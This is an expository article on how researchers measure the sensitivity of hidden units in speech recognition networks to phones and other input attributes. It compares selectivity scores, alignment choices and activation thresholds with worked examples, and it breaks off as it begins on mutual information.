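# Explaining deep networks by the sensitivity of their hidden units to input attributes

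## Hidden units, attributes and what sensitivity is meant to explain

A deep neural network is a computer model that turns an input, such as recorded speech, into an output, such as a guess at which sound someone is making, by passing numbers through a stack of layers. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Each consists of units (also called neurons or nodes), and each unit produces one number, its activation, for each input. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs are mostly right. No one specifies what any single unit should do, so people can train a network that works well without knowing what its hidden units respond to.

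One way to study hidden units is to measure their sensitivity to an attribute, which is a property of the input that people can label, such as the speech sound, the speaker's gender or the pitch range. Researchers run many labelled inputs through the trained network, record the activations, and calculate each unit's sensitivity, which is how much its activation depends on the attribute. They hope that enough of these measurements will together explain what the network has learned, in terms a phonetician already knows. But calling a unit sensitive implies less than it seems to, so the measurements may explain less than researchers hope.

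### From a recording to an activation

The single word "suit", from a collection of read American English called TIMIT, is enough to show how the method works. According to the catalogue entry reproduced in the notes to Kaldi, a speech recognition toolkit, TIMIT has 630 speakers reading ten sentences each, recorded at 16,000 samples per second, with transcriptions that mark when each sound starts and stops. One of the sentences is "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". In a copy on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, one speaker's "suit" runs from sample 16,334 to sample 21,199, about three tenths of a second. The transcribers divided it into an /s/ of 110 milliseconds, a vowel (/ux/) of 146 milliseconds, and a glottal stop (/q/, a catch in the throat) of 49 milliseconds.

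Each of those pieces is a phone, which Stanford University's *Lecture 2* on phonetics defines as any distinct speech sound or gesture. A phoneme is more abstract: it is a sound that makes a difference to meaning. The last phoneme of "suit" is /t/, because /t/ distinguishes the word from "soon", but this speaker produced a glottal stop instead, and the phone label records that. Many papers on networks use the two terms interchangeably, which is mostly harmless.

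A speech network usually receives the energy in a set of frequency bands, rather than phones or the raw sound wave. To compute these energies, software first cuts the audio into short overlapping slices called frames. Course slides from the University of Toronto (2026) give typical frame lengths of 25 to 40 milliseconds, with a new frame starting every 10 to 30. At one frame per 10 milliseconds, "suit" comes to about thirty frames, eleven of them in the /s/. The software then computes the energy in each band for every frame.

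A phone-based acoustic model takes these frames and returns, for each one, a probability for every phone. It is the part of a speech recogniser that estimates which sounds are present, before later stages work out the words. *Reverse-engineering the cortical processing of speech* (Mesgarani) describes a small one, with an input window of 11 frames, five hidden layers of 256 units each, and 41 outputs that stand for the speech sounds it has to tell apart. Working recognisers of the period were larger. The voice-search model in *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seltzer and colleagues, 2013) had 957 input numbers, seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each, and 1,803 outputs that stood for finer categories than whole phones.

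In both networks a hidden unit does the same small sum. Unit $j$ takes the numbers $v_i$ from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds a constant $a_j$, and squashes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

$$h_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ij} v_i + a_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

As the window slides across "suit", unit $j$ therefore produces about thirty activations, and the TIMIT labels give the phone that goes with each. The window's eleven frames, each 25 milliseconds long and spaced 10 milliseconds apart, cover 125 milliseconds of audio. That is longer than the whole /s/, so every activation labelled as this /s/ also depends a little on the end of "dark" or on the vowel that follows.

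### The origin in recordings from the brain

Neuroscientists studied what single cells respond to long before deep networks existed. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) traces the practice through Hubel and Wiesel, who found in 1959 that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular places. *Phonetic Feature Encoding in Human Superior Temporal Gyrus* (Mesgarani, Cheung and colleagues, 2014) set the pattern for such studies of speech. The superior temporal gyrus is a strip of cortex on the side of the brain, and it responds more to speech than to other sounds.

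Mesgarani and colleagues recorded from six patients awaiting epilepsy surgery, who already had grids of electrodes on the surface of the brain, as they listened to 500 sentences from 400 speakers. They cut the sentences into phonemes and averaged each electrode's response to each phoneme. One electrode responded strongly to the plosives /p/, /t/, /k/, /b/, /d/ and /g/, in which the speaker blocks the air and then releases it. Another responded to /s/, /z/ and the "sh" sound, another to the nasals, and others to particular sets of vowels. To measure this selectivity, they counted, for each electrode and phoneme, how many of the other 32 phonemes produced a statistically different response.

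Most electrodes were selective for a group of phonemes, hardly ever for just one. The groups followed phonetic features, the properties linguists use to classify sounds. How the speaker obstructs the air mattered most, followed by where in the mouth the obstruction occurs. The preferences also had an acoustic explanation, since electrodes that favoured /s/ and similar sounds responded to the high-frequency energy those sounds share. So the /s/ of "suit" should activate such an electrode, but it is hard to say whether the electrode is selective for a phonetic category or for a hiss.

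A year later, in *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015) asked the same question about the hidden units of a network trained to recognise phonemes. They reported that these units were also selective for phonetic features, and described the result as mirroring the findings in auditory cortex.

The comparison between electrodes and hidden units is looser than it looks, because a surface electrode picks up thousands of neurons at once, as Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*. They pushed thin probes down through the same region and recorded 685 single neurons, of which 420 responded to speech. Where these neurons responded to particular speech sounds, they also preferred groups of sounds with shared features, so that part of the 2014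 findings held for single neurons. But every site also contained neurons that followed something else, such as pitch or the onset of a sentence, and a surface recording blends all these responses. In a network, researchers can read every unit exactly on any input and change any unit, which makes it a much better place than a brain to find out how much selectivity matters.

### Two things that "sensitivity" can mean

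Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, call a response sensitive to a feature when the response is informative about the feature. Applied to a hidden unit, this is a comparison across many inputs. Take all the frames with the label /s/ and all the frames with other labels. If the unit's activations are distributed differently in the two groups, the unit is sensitive to whether the phone is /s/. Nobody has altered an input to establish this. (Medicine has a further meaning, the share of true cases that a test detects, which Pohl and colleagues warn against confusing with theirs.)

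Much of machine learning uses the word differently, for the change in an output when someone makes a small change to one input. Take a single frame of /s/, raise the energy in one frequency band slightly, and see how far the activation moves. This is a derivative, or gradient. Yu and colleagues studied it layer by layer. If $\delta$ is a small change in the numbers entering a layer with weight matrix $W$, the change leaving it is approximately

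$$\delta' \approx \mathrm{diag}\big(h \circ (1-h)\big)\, W^{T} \delta$$

where $h$ is the list of the layer's activations and $\circ$ multiplies element by element. The factor $h(1-h)$ is at most 0.25, and it is close to zero for a unit whose activation is near 0 or 1. In a network with six hidden layers, Yu and colleagues found that the factor bounding the growth of a small disturbance was below one on average in every layer, so that disturbances tend to die out on the way up. Its maximum was above one, which they considered necessary, since a network has to magnify differences near the border between two classes.

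A unit can have a high value of one quantity and a low value of the other. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.99 on every /s/ frame and 0.01 on every other frame. Its activation depends almost as strongly as possible on the label, yet $h(1-h)$ is about 0.01 on all of these frames, a twenty-fifth of its maximum, so a small change to the input will barely move the activation. A unit whose activation stays near 0.5 and follows loudness could have a large gradient and no relation to phones. A low gradient is therefore not evidence that a unit's activation doesn't depend on an attribute. From here on, "sensitivity" means the dependence of activation on a labelled attribute, and "gradient" means the response of activation to small changes in the input.

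### Variation, readability and use

Someone who calls unit 17 in the fifth hidden layer "an /s/ unit" could be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest is variation, meaning that the unit's activation differs between /s/ and other phones. This is very easy to satisfy with enough data. Suppose the unit averages 0.42 on /s/ and 0.40 on everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. Over 20,000 independent frames of each, the difference is ten times its standard error, so it is real beyond reasonable doubt. But it barely helps to classify a single frame. If the spreads are bell-shaped and both groups are equally common, someone guessing from one activation whether the frame was /s/ would be right about 52 per cent of the time.

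A unit can also respond strongly without its response varying with the attribute. *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2025) assigns a unit to a cluster of similar frames when the unit is active in more than a set share of them. Some units met this threshold for every cluster. These units respond to speech in general, so their activity during an /s/ doesn't help identify the sound as an /s/. The method therefore keeps only units that meet the threshold for exactly one cluster.

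Readability is a stronger property than variation, because it means that someone can recover the attribute from the activation. Any statistical dependence carries some information, so readability differs from variation in requiring a certain amount of information and restricting who does the reading. Without that restriction, the hidden layers would look pointless, since no layer can hold more information about the phone than the input audio does, and a sufficiently clever reader would do best with the audio itself. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of an object in a form that needs a great deal of further processing. Researchers therefore tend to allow only a simple reader, often a linear classifier, called a probe, that they train on the activations without changing the network.

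Much of the current work on speech networks examines what information can be read from their layers. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained probes on every main layer of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two models that learn from audio without transcripts, at successive points in their training. The probes could detect boundaries between phones from the earliest checkpoints, but could identify phonemes only as training went on. In HuBERT's second training stage, phoneme identity moved to the upper-middle layers. These results describe whole layers, and a layer can make a phone easy to read even if no single unit in it does.

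The third claim is that the network uses the unit to tell /s/ from other phones. This causal claim predicts that changing the unit's activation while keeping the input fixed will change the phone probabilities. Neither averages nor probes can establish it. Baker and colleagues, who distinguish three similar levels (information, usable, used), note that a state can hold relevant information in an easily decoded form and still have no causal effect. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) adds that in sensory systems a functional interpretation is so compelling that researchers sometimes jump to it from the mere presence of information.

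A small construction shows how far apart variation and use can be. Put unit 17 in the last hidden layer of the 41-output network, and let its activation $h$ be 0.9 on every /s/ frame, including the eleven in "suit", and 0.1 on all others. Variation holds, and so does readability, since anyone could pick out the /s/ frames without error. Now let the unit's outgoing weight be the same number $c$ for all 41 outputs. If $s_k$ is the score that output $k$ receives from everything else in the layer, the network computes its probability for phone $k$ as

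$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k + ch}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + ch}} = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The unit raises all the scores by the same amount, which cancels when the network computes the probabilities. Changing $h$ to zero or any other value therefore leaves every probability unchanged. The network recognises the /s/ in "suit" without relying on this unit.

Training would tend to make those equal weights differ, so the exact case is artificial, but milder versions are a real concern. Pohl and colleagues give a biological example in which a person decides whether to eat an apple. Activity from the brain area that registers ripeness spills over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision. The neighbouring area's activity then correlates with ripeness and even with the choice, but doesn't contribute to the choice. The studies of image classifiers that Barrett and colleagues review found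 at most a weak relation between how selective a unit is for a class and how much accuracy the network loses without that unit.

A hidden unit can matter to the output in combination with others even when its own activation is almost uninterpretable. Showing that a unit affects the output also does not establish which attribute it should be labelled with. Suppose that switching off unit 17 in a real network made the network miss the /s/ in "suit". The unit might still be responding to high-frequency noise from any source, so a recording of a leaking tyre would test the label better than another thousand sentences.

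## Choosing attributes, labelling the input and recording activations

To measure how sensitive a unit is to /s/, researchers have to choose which sounds to compare /s/ with, decide where the /s/ starts and stops in the recording, and pick a number to represent the unit's response. Papers tend to cover these choices in a few lines, although a different choice can make a unit that seemed selective appear unselective.

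### The set of attributes

The most direct option is to use the phones themselves. Sim (2016), in *Sensitivity-Characterised Activity Neurogram (SCAN)*, sorted the hidden units of an acoustic model by their responses to 40 phones, including silence. Nagamine and colleagues used broader phonetic features, which *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) lists as manner and place of articulation, and voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate).

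Researchers can also apply several sets of attributes to one network. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, did this with MelHuBERT, a relative of HuBERT. They grouped 39 phones into 15 vowels, 15 voiced consonants and 9 unvoiced consonants, and separately used the speaker's gender and pitch. For pitch, they divided the data into thirds at 129.03 and 179.78 Hz and left out unvoiced consonants, which have no pitch. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, studied a general audio network using sound events, languages, emotions, musical genres and octaves.

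The analysis can only describe units in terms of the attributes in the chosen set. Sim's 40 phones don't include a glottal stop, so software that labels "suit" from a dictionary would call its last sound /t/ even when the speaker uses a glottal stop. A unit that responds only to glottal stops would then look like a rather unreliable /t/ unit. Leaving out an attribute can also make a unit look unselective. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 on silence and 0.1 on each of the other 39 phones. It is clearly a silence unit, but if the set didn't include silence, it would appear to respond equally to everything.

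Grouping can hide how specific a unit is. If the set contains only the three broad classes, a unit for /s/ alone and a unit for all nine unvoiced consonants get the same label. Some sounds also don't fit a class well. Lin and colleagues counted /r/, /y/, /w/ and /l/ as voiced consonants, but based on the units active for them, these sounds fell between the vowels and the other consonants.

A label may also be just the nearest available name. Kawamura and colleagues compared the units they had found for matching classes in two collections of sound recordings. The units for "Train" in one collection overlapped more with the units for "Wind" in the other than with its train units, perhaps because recordings of trains contain wind noise. No analysis restricted to the first collection's labels could have revealed this. (Overlapping attributes, such as gender and pitch, cause a similar problem,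 which belongs with the checking of labels.)

### Deciding which frames are /s/

Few collections have phone labels placed by hand, so most studies use a forced aligner, a program that takes a recording and its transcript and works out which frames belong to each phone. In a hard alignment, the program finds the single most probable sequence (usually with a procedure called the Viterbi algorithm) and gives each frame one label. In a soft alignment, it weighs all the possible sequences and gives each frame $t$ a probability $\gamma_s(t)$ for every phone $s$. In both cases the average activation of a unit on phone $s$ is

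$$\bar h(s) = \frac{\sum_t \gamma_s(t)\,h(t)}{\sum_t \gamma_s(t)}$$

where $h(t)$ is the unit's activation at frame $t$. For a hard alignment $\gamma_s(t)$ is always 0 or 1, and this is an ordinary average. Take a frame at the border between the /s/ and the vowel of "suit", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A hard alignment counts it wholly as /s/, and a soft one counts it partly towards each phone. Soft labels help where the aligner is unsure, but not where it is confidently wrong.

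Sim allowed for both kinds and used the same hard alignments that he had used to train the network. This was convenient, but the network had already learned to reproduce those labels, including any mistakes in them. Some of the agreement between units and labels may therefore come from the aligner.

Even human transcribers disagree about where phones begin. Zolkepli (2026) collects figures on this in *Where Words Begin and End*. Four transcribers of the Buckeye corpus of American conversation placed 79 per cent of their phone boundaries within 20 milliseconds of each other, and three labellers of spontaneous German placed 93 per cent that close. Automatic aligners are now fairly close to this level of agreement. McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026) compared several aligners with hand-corrected boundaries in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*. The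 American English model of their own aligner was off by an average of 12.1 milliseconds on TIMIT and 13.9 on Buckeye, while the worst aligner they tested was off by more than 40 on both.

An average boundary error of 12 milliseconds gives the wrong label to about 15 per cent of the audio, because a typical TIMIT phone lasts only 82 milliseconds and there is about one boundary per phone. If a unit's true activation is 0.9 on /s/ and 0.1 on everything else, its measured average on /s/ drops to 0.78. The missing activity is counted towards the phones that tend to occur next to /s/, so more data won't remove this bias. Many self-supervised models also produce only one frame every 20 milliseconds, or about four per typical phone.

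Some disagreements are about conventions. A stop such as /t/ begins with a closure, the short silence before the burst. Zolkepli notes that TIMIT's labels include this closure in the stop, but the common reduction of TIMIT to 39 phones groups closures with silence. The choice of scheme therefore determines whether a unit that responds to the quiet before a burst counts as a stop unit or a silence unit.

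*A computational model of early language acquisition* (2019) avoided uncertain boundaries by measuring selectivity only on the middle frame of each phone. This seems to lose little, at least for whole layers. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether arithmetic on a layer's activations, such as /b/ minus /d/ plus /t/, gives something close to /p/. The middle frame worked about as well as an average over the whole phone, and often better. However, a study that keeps only middle frames will miss any unit that responds to the change from one phone to the next.

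### How much audio reaches a unit

In *Towards Visually Grounded Sub-Word Speech Unit Discovery*, Harwath and Glass (2019) found such responses in DAVEnet, a network that learns to match spoken captions with photographs. A unit's receptive field (the stretch of input that can affect it) is 25 milliseconds in the first layer, 125 in the second and 400 in the third, while a typical phone lasts 82. Harwath and Glass measured the total strength of the second layer's activations over time and found 39,871 peaks in 1,344 TIMIT sentences. The 40 milliseconds around each peak contained a boundary between two phones in 76.5 per cent of cases and fell inside a single phone in only 18.1 per cent. The second layer therefore tends to be most active near phone boundaries, which middle-frame sampling discards.

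The input to Sim's acoustic model is wider than the 11-frame window across "suit". It also joins 11 frames, but each comes from a window of seven frames, so the input covers 17. At the same frame length and spacing, that is 185 milliseconds, or more than two typical phones.

The self-supervised models are Transformers, networks in which each frame can draw on every other frame of the recording. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, measured how much context such models use by cutting away distant audio. They concluded that HuBERT uses about two seconds on either side of a frame, enough for some two dozen phones each way. But most of this context has little effect. When they measured gradients, the influence of the input fell steeply with distance from the centre frame, and the share of influence from outside that frame increased with depth until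 about the seventh of twelve layers. More context doesn't necessarily make phones clearer. In a different self-supervised model, Robertson and Dunbar (2023), in *Bigger is not Always Better*, found that phones were easiest to tell apart with about 40 milliseconds of preceding audio, and markedly harder beyond about 320.

Choi and colleagues found that a frame's activations represent the neighbouring phones largely separately from the current one. They took the middle frames of many phones and subtracted the average activations for unvoiced phones from the average for voiced ones, which gave a direction in activation space for "the current phone is voiced". They then sorted the same frames by whether the *previous* phone was voiced and obtained a second direction. The two were nearly orthogonal (at right angles), as were the directions for other features and for the next phone. A frame in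 the vowel of "suit" therefore holds information about the /s/ before it and the sound after it, as well as the vowel itself. In WavLM, another self-supervised model, the representation of a phone changed from "next" to "current" at TIMIT's hand-marked boundaries on average, rather than at a fixed distance in time.

Separate directions don't guarantee separate units. Let $c$ be 1 if the current phone is voiced and $-1$ if not, let $p$ be the same for the previous phone, and suppose two units have the activations

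$$h_1 = c + p, \qquad h_2 = c - p$$

The directions for $c$ and $p$ are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are orthogonal. We can recover $c$ from the sum of the two units and $p$ from their difference. But each unit depends equally on both phones, so labelling frames only by the current phone would make half of this dependence look like noise. Scoring every unit against the previous and next phones too helps guard against this and takes little extra effort.

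### When a unit counts as active

For the sigmoid units of older acoustic models, whose activations lie between 0 and 1, Sim averaged the activation itself. The average includes both weak and strong responses, but it is the same for a unit that is always half active and one that is fully active half the time and otherwise inactive.

Newer networks mostly use other functions. A ReLU unit passes on its weighted sum $z$ if this is positive and otherwise gives zero, so "above zero" is a natural definition of active. GELU, common in Transformers, is smoother:

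$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) explains it as a ReLU with a random threshold instead of a fixed one at zero, averaged over that threshold. A GELU unit has no point at which it switches off. For negative $z$ it gives small negative values, down to about $-0.17$.

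Kawamura and colleagues count a unit as active on a sound clip if its activation is above zero, a rule they took from research on language models. Their definition doesn't specify how to combine a unit's many activations within a clip into a single yes or no. Lin and colleagues considered the threshold unclear for GELU, so they rank a layer's units in each frame by the absolute value of their activations and count the top 1 per cent as active, or about 31 of the layer's 3,072 units.

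Two hypothetical units show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a unit needs an absolute value of at least 1.5 to reach the top 1 per cent of any frame.

| Measure of response | Unit A: 2.0 on /s/, 0.2 on other phones | Unit B: −0.15 on /s/, 0.05 on other phones |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 2.0 against 0.2 | −0.15 against 0.05 |
| Active if above zero | active on every frame | active on every frame except /s/ |
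| Active if in the top 1% by absolute value | active on /s/ only | never active |

Counting positive values records the sign of an activation but not its strength, so it misses unit A's tenfold preference for /s/. Ranking finds unit A but misses unit B. Because ranking uses absolute values, a negative activation that reaches the top 1 per cent is indistinguishable from a positive one. Ranking also fixes the number of active units, so it can't show that one phone activates the whole layer more than another, and a unit can become "active" merely because other units' activations have weakened.

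Averages also have a problem here, because Sim's score divides a unit's total response among the phones, which only works if no activation is negative. He notes that other activation functions may need rescaling. But adding 0.17 to all of unit A's activations, to offset GELU's minimum of about −0.17, cuts its preference for /s/ from ten to one to about six to one.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* gives evidence that language models use the negative values of their hidden units. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) took three models with SiLU, a close relative of GELU, and picked the 1 per cent of units in each layer whose weighted sums had the least bell-shaped distributions. When they set only the negative sums of these units to zero, the models became much worse at predicting text and at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. To do equal damage to text prediction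 with the most bell-shaped units, they had to alter between 20 and 50 per cent of each layer, and grammar then suffered far less. Speech networks may differ, but it would be unwise to assume that their negative activations can be ignored.

A study can also record either $z$, the value before the activation function, or the activation after it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, uses both. It trains probes on the values after GELU, because the next part of the network takes weighted sums of those values, but it often plots the values before GELU, where the negative range is easier to see.

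### Which units to record

In an older acoustic model the choice is easy, because each hidden layer has one set of units. Sim recorded all seven layers of 2,048. A Transformer block has several candidates. First it combines information across frames, and then two feed-forward layers process each frame separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(xW_1^{\top})\,W_2$$

Here $x$ is the block's description of one frame, and $f$ is a function such as GELU. Lin and colleagues record $f(xW_1^{\top})$, the output of the first feed-forward layer. They follow an interpretation in which each unit $i$ of this layer has a key $k_i$ (a row of $W_1$) and a value $v_i$ (a row of $W_2$), so that the formula becomes

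$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

The activation measures how well the frame matches the unit's key, and it determines how much of the unit's value goes into the sum. Setting one activation to zero removes only that unit's term, which is convenient for later experiments.

This layer is also preferable mathematically because the function $f$ acts on each of its coordinates separately, which makes them distinct in the network's computation. The output of the whole block has no such step, so rotating it and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would give a network that has completely different units but computes the same thing, apart from details of normalisation.

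Recording only first-layer units can miss attributes that the block represents. If no first-layer unit responds to pitch, pitch may still be present in the parts of the block that combine frames, or spread over many units. Papers on whole layers usually use "layer 8" to mean the output of the second feed-forward layer, so their results are not directly comparable with those for first-layer units.

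### What a study needs to report

To repeat a measurement of sensitivity, another group needs:

- the exact version of the trained network, including any later training
- the recordings, and the number of frames or clips for each attribute value, since unequal class sizes change some scores
- every attribute value, with the limits of any ranges, the treatment of silence and stop closures, and any sounds left out
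- the source of the labels (people or a named aligner), whether the alignment is hard or soft, and whether the network learned from the same labels
- the length and spacing of frames, and whether the study used all frames, middle frames or an average over each phone
- the amount of audio that can affect a unit, and any test for the influence of neighbouring phones
- the layer and the exact point within it, including whether the values come from before or after the activation function
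- the rule for "active", with its threshold, its treatment of negative values and any rescaling, and the way frames combine into a result for a clip

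## Scoring how sensitive a unit is

After the recording, each unit has a long list of activations, each labeled with a phone. To compare thousands of units, researchers reduce each list to a score. They use several kinds of score, which often give conflicting results for the same unit, so calling a unit "selective" means little without naming the score. An example with one invented unit and four sounds (/aa/ is the vowel in "dark") shows where much of the conflict comes from.

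| | Silence | /s/ | /aa/ | /n/ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of frames | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Mean activation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Most people would call this an /s/ unit, since it is four times as active on /s/ as on anything else.

### Shares of activation, and the trouble with common sounds

Sim defines the sensitivity of a unit to phone $s$ as

$$a(s) = \frac{\sum_t \gamma_s(t)\,h(t)}{\sum_{s'}\sum_t \gamma_{s'}(t)\,h(t)}$$

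where $h(t)$ is again the activation at frame $t$ and $\gamma_s(t)$ the probability that the frame belongs to $s$. The numerator is the total activation on frames of $s$, and the denominator is the total over all phones. The shares for all the phones, listed together, are the unit's activity vector, and they sum to one.

For the invented unit, the totals are 1,000 for silence, 800 for /s/, 200 for /aa/ and 100 for /n/, which give shares of 0.476, 0.381, 0.095 and 0.048. Classifying the unit by its largest share would wrongly make it a silence unit, because silence ranks first only by having five times as many frames as /s/. If we first divide each total by its number of frames to get class means, the share for /s/ is 0.571 and the other three are 0.143 each.

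To summarise an activity vector in one number, Sim uses its normalised entropy:

$$E = \frac{-\sum_s a(s)\log a(s)}{\log S}$$

where $S$ is the number of phones. $E$ is 0 if all the activation falls on one phone and 1 if every phone gets an equal share. The invented unit has an entropy of 0.79 with summed activations and 0.83 with class means. The two numbers are close, but they describe a preference for different sounds, so the entropy alone would not reveal the mistake.

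The summed version can also put units in the wrong order. Here are the invented unit and two others, with the same numbers of frames:

| Mean activation on silence, /s/, /aa/, /n/ | Entropy from sums | Entropy from class means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.08, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The unit in the middle row has the same activation whatever the sound, but when activations are summed it has the lowest entropy of the three and so appears the most sensitive. Its shares are just the frequencies of the four sounds. The unit in the bottom row is ten times as active on /n/ as on silence, but this happens to cancel the difference in frame counts, so the unit appears to have no preference.

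Sim calls a unit insensitive when its activity vector is uniform, and sensitive when it has a higher probability of being active if the sound belongs to a given phone. Both descriptions fit class means but not the printed formula. He also reports many units with an entropy of 1, which the printed formula would give only to units like the one in the bottom row. He may therefore have divided by frame counts in practice, though he doesn't say so. When he finds unusually high activity on silence, he mentions that the training data contain relatively more frames of silence than of other phones. The extra frames could have led more units to respond to silence, or they could have inflated the sums.

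The summed version does have a sensible interpretation. For a unit that is always either fully on or fully off, the share for silence is the probability that a frame is silence, given that the unit is on. In ordinary speech with long pauses, silence would be the best guess for a frame in which the invented unit is on, but it is a mistake to read this as a preference for silence.

Dividing by frame counts is the simplest remedy, and it uses all the data. *Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks* (Räsänen, Nagamine and Mesgarani, 2016) leaves out silences and stop closures. This removes the most common class, but some of the remaining phones are still more common than others. *Inferring phonemic classes from CNN activation maps using clustering techniques* (Pellegrini and Mouysset, 2016) uses exactly 100 samples of each of 33 French phones.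 This makes the classes equal, but all the samples are ones that the network classified correctly. Leaving out the network's mistakes will make a unit that fails on difficult examples of /s/ look more reliable.

Entropy also depends on the number of phones in the set, even when it is computed from class means. If the invented unit were scored on 40 phones instead of four, with a mean of 0.8 on /s/ and 0.2 on each of the other 39, it would still be four times as active on /s/ as on any other phone. But its entropy would rise from 0.83 to 0.98, which is hard to tell from 1 on a graph. Entropies from studies with different phone sets are therefore not comparable, and a value close to 1 doesn't rule out a clear preference for one phone among many.

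### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, studied image classifiers with a score adapted from neuroscience. It compares the class with the highest mean activation, $\mu_{\max}$, with the mean for the remaining classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

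For the invented unit, the index is $(0.8 - 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6$. The index depends only on the ratio of the two means, so a ratio of four to one always gives 0.6, whether there are four phones or 40. A score of 0.9 requires a ratio of 19 to one.

Class frequency can still affect the index through the "mean for the remaining classes", which one can compute by averaging the class means or by pooling all the remaining frames and averaging those. The choice makes no difference for the invented unit, whose other means are all 0.2. But for the unit with means of 0.08, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, averaging the class means gives an index of 0.46, while pooling the frames gives 0.65 because most of the pooled frames are silence.

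Negative activations make the index invalid, as they do the shares in an activity vector. A GELU unit with a mean of 0.1 on one phone and −0.08 on the rest would score 0.18 / 0.02 = 9, although the index should not exceed 1.

A unit that responds to a group of phonemes gets a lower index than a unit that responds to only one, even if it distinguishes the group just as cleanly. For example, with 33 phonemes, a unit with a mean of 0.8 on each of the six plosives and 0.1 on everything else has an index of 0.59, while a unit with a mean of 0.8 on /t/ alone has an index of 0.78. The first unit would also get 0.78 if the attribute set contained "plosive" as a single class. Electrodes and hidden units both tend to respond most to groups of phonemes with shared phonetic features, so an index calculated over single phonemes will understate how orderly their responses are.

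A more serious limitation of the index is that, like the activity vector, it uses only means. The invented unit could have an activation of exactly 0.8 on every /s/ frame and exactly 0.2 on every other frame, which would separate the /s/ frames from the rest without error. Or it could be fully on for 80 per cent of /s/ frames and 20 per cent of all others, and off the rest of the time, so that it was on for 800 frames of /s/ and 1,300 frames of something else. Both versions have an index of 0.6. Räsänen and colleagues used the F-ratio, which can distinguish them because it compares the variance of the activations between phones with the variance within each phone, and is lower when there is more scatter within phones.

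### The phoneme selectivity index

The phoneme selectivity index uses a statistical test to account for scatter. For one unit and one phoneme, it is the number of other phonemes that evoke a statistically distinguishable response from that unit. The index comes from the 2014 electrode study, and Nagamine and colleagues applied it to hidden units. Each unit gets one score per phoneme, between 0 and 32 if there are 33 phonemes.

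*A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding* describes the procedure for the units of a computer model. A unit's response to each spoken example of a phoneme is the largest absolute value the unit reaches during that phoneme. A rank-sum test then compares two phonemes at a time. It ranks their responses together from lowest to highest and checks whether the responses to one phoneme rank higher than they would if the two had the same distribution. If the probability of such a large difference arising by chance is below 0.01, and the other phoneme has the lower median, the index goes up by one.

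*The auditory representation of speech sounds in human motor cortex* counts every phoneme whose responses differ, without stating that they must be lower, and corrects for the number of comparisons. The invented unit would get the full score of 3 for /s/ under either version, provided its activations don't vary too widely. A unit with means of 0.2 on /s/ and 0.8 on the other three sounds would also get 3 for /s/ if any difference counts, even though it responds least to that sound, but it would get 0 if only lower medians count.

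Unlike the class selectivity index, the phoneme selectivity index works well for units that respond to a group of phonemes. A unit that responds equally to the six plosives and differently to the other 27 phonemes can score 27 for each plosive. In the part of the 2015 network study that Mesgarani reproduces, a unit needs a score of at least 25 to count as selective for a phoneme, so this unit would be selective for all six. Units selective for the same phoneme can still behave differently. Of three units selective for /t/ in the first hidden layer, one also responded to a preceding /s/ or similar sound, and the other two responded only to the /t/.

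The index increases with the amount of data, which makes it awkward to compare across studies. In the earlier example, a unit averages 0.42 on /s/ and 0.40 on everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 examples of each phoneme, the difference is 0.7 standard errors and the index for /s/ will be close to 0. With 5,000 examples, the difference is five standard errors and the index will be close to its maximum of 32, even though the unit is no better at identifying /s/.

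Researchers can guard against this by also reporting the size of the difference. *A computational model of early language acquisition from audiovisual experiences* uses the $t$ statistics from its tests as a measure of effect size. This works for the paper's purpose of comparing layers of one network on the same recordings. But $t$ also increases with the amount of data, while the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, here 0.1, does not.

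### Mutual information

All of these scores ask, in one way or another, whether a unit separates one phone from the rest. Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces the uncertainty about which phone is present, whatever the pattern:

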